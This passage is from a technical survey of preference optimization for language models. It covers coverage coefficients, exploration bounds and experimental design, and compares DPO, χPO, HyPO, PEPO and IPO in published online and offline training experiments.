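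With numerical rewards between 0 and 1, SpannerSampling needs on the order of d²/(β·min(ε, β)) reward labels, regardless of coverage. For d = 10 and β = ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 labels, ignoring constants. If C_max is e^10, the bound on generated responses is about 2 × 10^14. That is too many to generate for a real model, though the bound may be far from tight. The example still shows how a method can save annotators' time by using more computation.

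Changing the training loss is not enough to keep both the amount of feedback and the running time of exploration manageable. Foster and colleagues prove, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no algorithm exploring only with linear softmax policies can always do both. XPO is such an algorithm, so although it uses labels efficiently, its loss may be very hard to minimize. The result does not apply to SpannerSampling, which filters and reweights samples from π_ref in ways that no single linear softmax policy can imitate.

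Exploring one token at a time can help further. If π* at most doubles each token's probability, the density ratio for a 100-token response can still reach 2^100, or about 10^30. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose computation depends on the token-level ratio, which is at most 2 in this example. The algorithm requires the optimal policy to be a linear softmax at every token, which a linear reward for whole responses does not guarantee.

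### Why greedy sampling can also succeed

Wu and colleagues prove that a learner needs no exploration bonus at all, which seems to contradict the exponential lower bound. In each round, their algorithm samples one response from the current policy and one from π_ref, collects a label, refits the preference model by maximum likelihood and adopts the policy that is optimal under the fit. With high probability, the total shortfall over T rounds is at most of order

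e^(1/β)·d_E·log(NT),

where N is the number of candidate preference models and d_E, the eluder dimension, measures how often new pairs can still surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. The total grows only logarithmically with T, for general preferences as well as for the Bradley–Terry model.

The contradiction disappears because the bound includes the factor e^(1/β), the same limit on density ratios as in their offline bound. At β = 0.1, a large labelling project could collect enough labels to offset this factor. At β = 0.01, the factor is about 10^43, so the bound is consistent with online DPO finding nothing for 134,000 rounds.

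This online result adds a limit on the loss incurred while learning, which matters if the model is serving users at the time. It doesn't show that on-policy labels are better than offline ones, because dividing the total shortfall by T gives an average of order e^(1/β)·log(T)/T, and the corresponding offline bound already shrinks like 1/n.

### Choosing the pairs in advance

A developer who knows which features matter can choose responses that help estimate their weights, regardless of which responses π_ref tends to produce. In optimal experimental design, the choice is made by minimizing the largest variance of any prediction. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, for d features, some distribution of the observations reduces this largest variance to exactly d times the noise variance of one observation.

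Preference labels reveal only differences between responses to the same prompt, so Kim and colleagues adapt the method. For each prompt, they find the best distribution over responses after subtracting the average feature vector. They then decide how often to use each prompt by solving a second design problem over all prompts and responses. The largest variance under the combined design is at most d².

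In the running example with a separate feature for each response, the best design samples each response a third of the time. The largest variance is then 2, compared with 99 under π_ref, and about 444 of 1,000 pairs compare the third response with another one, instead of 20. If a single feature with values 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0 determines the reward, the best design compares only the second and third responses, because their feature values are furthest apart.

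Training has two rounds, each taking half its pairs from the design and half from the current policy. In the first round, the design pairs make the estimate accurate enough everywhere that the fitted policy covers the target to within a constant factor. In the second, the pairs from that policy make the estimate precise where the target puts its probability. For ε up to about 1/d, each round needs on the order of dR²/ε² pairs, and the bound does not involve C or λ. The error here weights each direction by its variance under π*, which also determines the shortfall in J_β when the error is small.

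For d = 10, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 100,000 pairs, similar to on-policy DPO. At R = 20, it rises to 400,000, while the term C·log(R/ε) for on-policy DPO rises to 2.6 billion. According to Kim and colleagues, the earlier exploration algorithm by Xiong and colleagues also does not depend on coverage, but it needs about d rounds and a new exploration policy after each round.

The on-policy half is not strictly necessary. The design's largest variance is at most d², so the variance under π* in any direction is at most d² times the variance under the design. Fitting only pairs from the design therefore reaches the same accuracy with at most about d² times as many pairs, or 10 million in the first example. These pairs could be collected in a single offline batch, and the number needed would still not depend on π_ref.

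For language models, the main obstacle is computing the design, which requires a separate optimization over all possible responses for every prompt. As with the confidence ellipsoid, the features must also stay fixed during training, or a design based on the starting model may stop being informative. Developers could approximate the design by generating responses from several models and choosing pairs whose features differ in many directions, but the theorem does not cover this approximation.

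### When on-policy labels are worth collecting

If π_ref gives good responses often enough for them to appear in the data, offline learning eventually reaches the same target without on-policy labels. Those labels only reduce the number of samples needed, and the reduction is large only when coverage is poor and the developer wants high accuracy. When the target is close to π_ref, C is close to 1, and even in theory a second round should add little.

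If good responses have tiny but positive probability, sampling from the current policy is not enough either, because the policy has to produce such a response before it can learn to produce it more often. The developer then needs exploration or responses from another source. A few good answers written by people or a stronger model could replace a very large number of samples from π_ref. If π_ref gives a response zero probability, so does every policy in the linear softmax class, and adding the response to the data would help only with a different reference policy.

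Better offline data is the strongest alternative to on-policy sampling when developers know in advance which comparisons would be informative. On-policy sampling doesn't require this knowledge, because the model's own responses show where more labels are needed. This is probably its main practical advantage, since nobody knows the relevant features of a large network before training. None of these theorems proves that on-policy sampling is necessary when someone can supply well-chosen pairs at the start.

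## Experiments that test the theory on language models

According to the theorems, certain changes to training should help, such as using samples from the current policy or penalizing rare responses more strongly. Researchers test this by making one change and comparing the resulting models. In most of these tests, a language model judges the answers, and a policy's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against a fixed opponent. The 2024 experiments used models with at most 11 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

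### The chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people had ranked. The reference policy was a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the generated summaries against a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three training runs, with standard errors.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
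|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

The theory predicts that a small β hurts DPO much more than it hurts the method with the mixed penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005, the KL penalty allows density ratios of up to e^200, or about 10^87, while the mixed penalty limits them to 201. The results agree, although Huang and colleagues loosened the mixed penalty's limit in some runs to stabilize training.

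The experiment doesn't show that χPO can beat a well-tuned DPO. Their best win rates, 56.5% and 55.8%, are statistically indistinguishable. Comparing them at equal β also favors χPO on robustness, because its penalty adds a second term to DPO's KL penalty. χPO's policies stayed closer to π_ref, so a stricter test would compare the methods at equal KL. The theorem also assumes that π_ref generated the summaries, but those in TL;DR came from people and other models.

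### Sampling the reverse KL

Song and colleagues used TL;DR to test HyPO, which is DPO plus a KL penalty estimated on the policy's own responses. They trained each model for one epoch, three times per method, and GPT-4 judged the outputs. With Pythia-2.8B, the win rate was 50.5% for HyPO and 44.4% for DPO, with standard deviations of 1.9 and 0.4 points. The KL from π_ref was 49 for HyPO and 69 for DPO. With Pythia-1.4B, the win rates were 46.4% and 42.2%, but the standard deviations were about 2.5 points, so with three runs per method this difference could be due to chance.

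HyPO penalizes the KL directly, so its lower KL is unsurprising. Its higher win rate is better evidence for the theory, but DPO with a larger β might also have stayed closer to π_ref and won more often. HyPO also has one more setting to tune than DPO.

They also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the averages for DPO and HyPO were almost equal, at 65.3 and 65.5. These results have no error estimates, so they are weaker evidence than the summarization runs.

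### New labels on the policy's own responses

In 2026, Kim and colleagues compared on-policy with offline DPO on TL;DR. They trained a small Pythia policy on pairs labeled by a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, and repeated the experiment five times with GPT-5-mini as the judge. On-policy training made large gains over five rounds. Offline training, which reused the first round's pairs for five epochs, got worse after the first epoch.

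They ran a similar comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with prompts from UltraFeedback and β = 0.05. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Corrected for length | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| Offline DPO, 3 epochs | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% | 43.5% |

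The theorem compares the two approaches with the same number of labels, but in these experiments each on-policy round used newly labelled pairs while the offline run reused its data. Part of the 4-point advantage may therefore come from having more distinct data. A closer test would give the offline learner new pairs from the starting policy in every round. AlpacaEval also has only 805 prompts, so a win rate near 45% can have a sampling error of up to 1.8 points, and the table reports a single result for each setting.

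The reward model ArmoRM supplied the labels for Llama, so the experiment shows that on-policy training can help a policy learn the preferences in ArmoRM's labels, at least as measured by another automated judge. It provides little evidence about noisy human labels, which the theorem assumes.

A second prediction is that repeated training with the previous policy as the reference pushes the policy too far. Kim and colleagues tested this with REBEL, a method that fits the policy's log-ratios to differences in reward-model scores. Its length-corrected win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while a version that corrects for the changing reference reached 44.1%. These differences are in the predicted direction but within the likely error. REBEL's regularization setting also rose by a factor of 10,000 between the first and third rounds.

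### Ensembles and the shape of the loss

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* tests PEPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The training data again came from UltraFeedback, and win rates were measured on AlpacaEval's prompts against the model before preference training. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply. PEPO's rose and levelled off, with three ensemble members for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. PEPO still did well with Yi-34B, the largest model in the experiments covered here.

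With the Llama model, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons, χPO won 70.7%, and DPO plus a supervised term won 69.7%, each at its best epoch. The corresponding figures with Mistral-7B were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. The standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points reflect variation between prompts but not between training runs.

Using too many ensemble members lowered the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter models, as expected, since each member then gets less data. But ensembles often improve predictions without pessimism, so showing that pessimism caused the gain would require comparing PEPO's minimum with a plain average of the same members. The main experiments also use PEPO's approximate, token-by-token version. In a smaller test on Llama, exact sampling gave a higher win rate but took longer.

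The paper attributes PEPO's lead over χPO to the unknown source of UltraFeedback's data. It tests this in a synthetic bandit problem, where the lead narrows when π_ref generates the data. This test gives more direct evidence than the language-model results, in which the methods differ in many other ways.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their curvature theory on a summarization benchmark. The squared loss of IPO did better than DPO's logistic loss, as they had predicted. Removing π_ref from the log-ratios made the policy slightly but consistently worse. However, IPO and DPO differ in their target policies as well as their curvature. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which IPO and DPO gave similar win rates at the same KL. The squared loss may therefore help mainly by keeping the policy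 from moving too far.

### A test of data coverage

Tang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether coverage explains the advantage of online training. Working with T5 models, they controlled the source of preferences by using an 11-billion-parameter preference model, trained on human comparisons, as the annotator. This model relabelled the training data and later evaluated the policies. The policies had 770 million parameters, as did a second preference model trained on the relabelled data.

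Both methods used the IPO loss. Offline training used the relabelled pairs, while online training used pairs from the current policy, labelled by the smaller preference model, so it received no new information from the simulated annotator. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks (summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations). It also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model, so differences in how far the policies had moved don't fully explain the gap.

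For the coverage test, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run, about 128,000 over 4,000 training steps, together with its label. Training on these pairs in their original order almost exactly reproduces the online run. But when they shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy from the same starting point, it did little better than one trained on the ordinary offline data, even though the responses and labels were the same as in the online run. Shuffling the pairs slightly didn't hurt performance, so the samples don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

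There were several exceptions. On Chatbot Arena, the shuffled data brought the offline policy much closer to the online one. With a loss that only imitates the preferred response in each pair, shuffled data matched online training over the KL range the runs reached. Using a policy with 11 billion parameters also narrowed the gap between online training and shuffled data on two of three tasks. Tang and colleagues accept that coverage may explain more of the gap in these cases, so their conclusion that coverage isn't a convincing explanation applies mainly to small policies and losses that contrast two responses.

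### Does shuffling test the coefficient in the theorems?

Tang and colleagues treat coverage as the diversity of responses and don't calculate a density ratio, but the design of their test limits how large that ratio can be. The shuffled data are an equal mixture of samples from about 4,000 successive policies, so none of these policies can be more than about 4,000 times as likely as the mixture to give any response. If the last 400 policies were nearly identical, the limit for each of them would be about 10. The data therefore cover the policy that online training found, in the sense that its density ratio is bounded.

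The failure on shuffled data is compatible with the theorems. IPO has no pessimism, so its guarantee requires the data to cover the policy it learns as well as the policy it should find. The learned policy may favor responses that none of the 4,000 policies gave. During online training, every batch came from the current policy, which always covers itself with a coefficient of 1. The result is evidence against the simpler idea that offline training will succeed if the data contain enough good and varied responses.

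The test can't show that poor coverage caused the failure either, since the order of the data affects gradient descent even when coverage is good. The data also contain few pairs that match an early response with a late one, because both responses in each pair came from the same policy. Coverage of such pairs can be much worse than coverage of single responses. IPO's target also depends on which responses it compares, so shuffled and online training can have different optima even with unlimited data.

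In another experiment, they sampled both responses in each pair from the final online policy, labeled the pairs with the 11-billion-parameter model, and trained a new policy offline from the original starting point. The new policy improved only slightly on that starting point, even though its training responses were far better.

A three-response example shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting policy is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the true rewards are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, and the data compare only the two good responses. With β = 0.1 and a separate logit for each response, gradient descent on the DPO loss ends at about (0.978, 0.016, 0.006). The policy now favors the better of the two good responses but still gives the bad one 98% of the time, because the bad one appears in no comparison. Imitating preferred responses would avoid this problem, which may be why the imitation loss worked so well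 on shuffled data.

Tang and colleagues found that offline training generally worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Widening the quality gap between the two responses didn't help by itself. This fits the example, where comparisons with the starting model's usual response would show that it is bad.

They present the failure as a conflict with theory, because IPO's optimum should improve on the policy that supplied the data, and suggest that the assumption of full support is to blame. But IPO also penalizes KL divergence from the starting model. At β = 0.1, the penalty on a data source with a KL of 5 from that model can cancel the source's entire 50% win rate against itself. The theory then does not guarantee that the optimum beats the data source.

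The classification results support the earlier counterexamples more clearly. Offline policies correctly ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs in the original data, while online policies correctly ranked about half or fewer but wrote better answers. A good fit to the labelled pairs was therefore a poor guide to the quality of a policy's answers.

### Why coverage is hard to measure

A direct test of the theorems would vary the coverage coefficient while keeping the number of pairs and the label quality fixed. The coefficient is hard to compute, partly because researchers often don't know the probabilities that the data source assigns to responses, as with the GPT-4 responses in UltraFeedback. The coefficient of the optimal policy also depends on the unknown true reward, and computing all-policy coverage would require a search over every policy in the class.

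Even when both policies are known, the coefficient C^π is hard to estimate from samples. In the earlier example of two policies that differ slightly at each of 500 steps, C^π is about 330 million. Averaging π/π_ref over 1,000 responses sampled from π would usually produce a large underestimate, because half of the true average comes from responses that π gives only about once in 80,000 draws.

Reweighting old data has a related problem. For estimating an average under π, n responses from π_ref are roughly as informative as n/C^π responses from π itself. In this example, even 100 million old responses are less informative than one new one. Methods that reweight preference pairs, such as the one by Ackermann and colleagues, therefore work best when the policy stays close to the data.

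KL is much easier to estimate than C^π. Tang and colleagues sampled one response to each of 256 prompts and summed the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at every token. A KL estimate also gives a lower bound on C^π, which is at least e^KL, but the bound can be very loose. In the 500-step example, the KL is about 10, which implies only that C^π is at least 24,000.

For the Pythia-2.8B policies of Song and colleagues, the same formula gives coefficients relative to π_ref of at least 10^21 for HyPO and 10^29 for DPO, although no summary was longer than 53 tokens. Either value makes the theorems' bounds larger than any possible loss, so the bounds can't explain the size of HyPO's 6-point advantage, even if the reasoning behind them correctly predicted its direction.

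A feature-based coverage coefficient could be far smaller. To measure it, researchers would have to choose features, such as the 4,096 numbers in the last layer of Llama-3-8B, and compare their variances under two policies. The result depends on the layer, and the features change during training. Sampling noise in directions where the data hardly vary can also dominate the coefficient. Dropping those directions would make the estimate more stable, but it would leave out the directions where coverage is worst.
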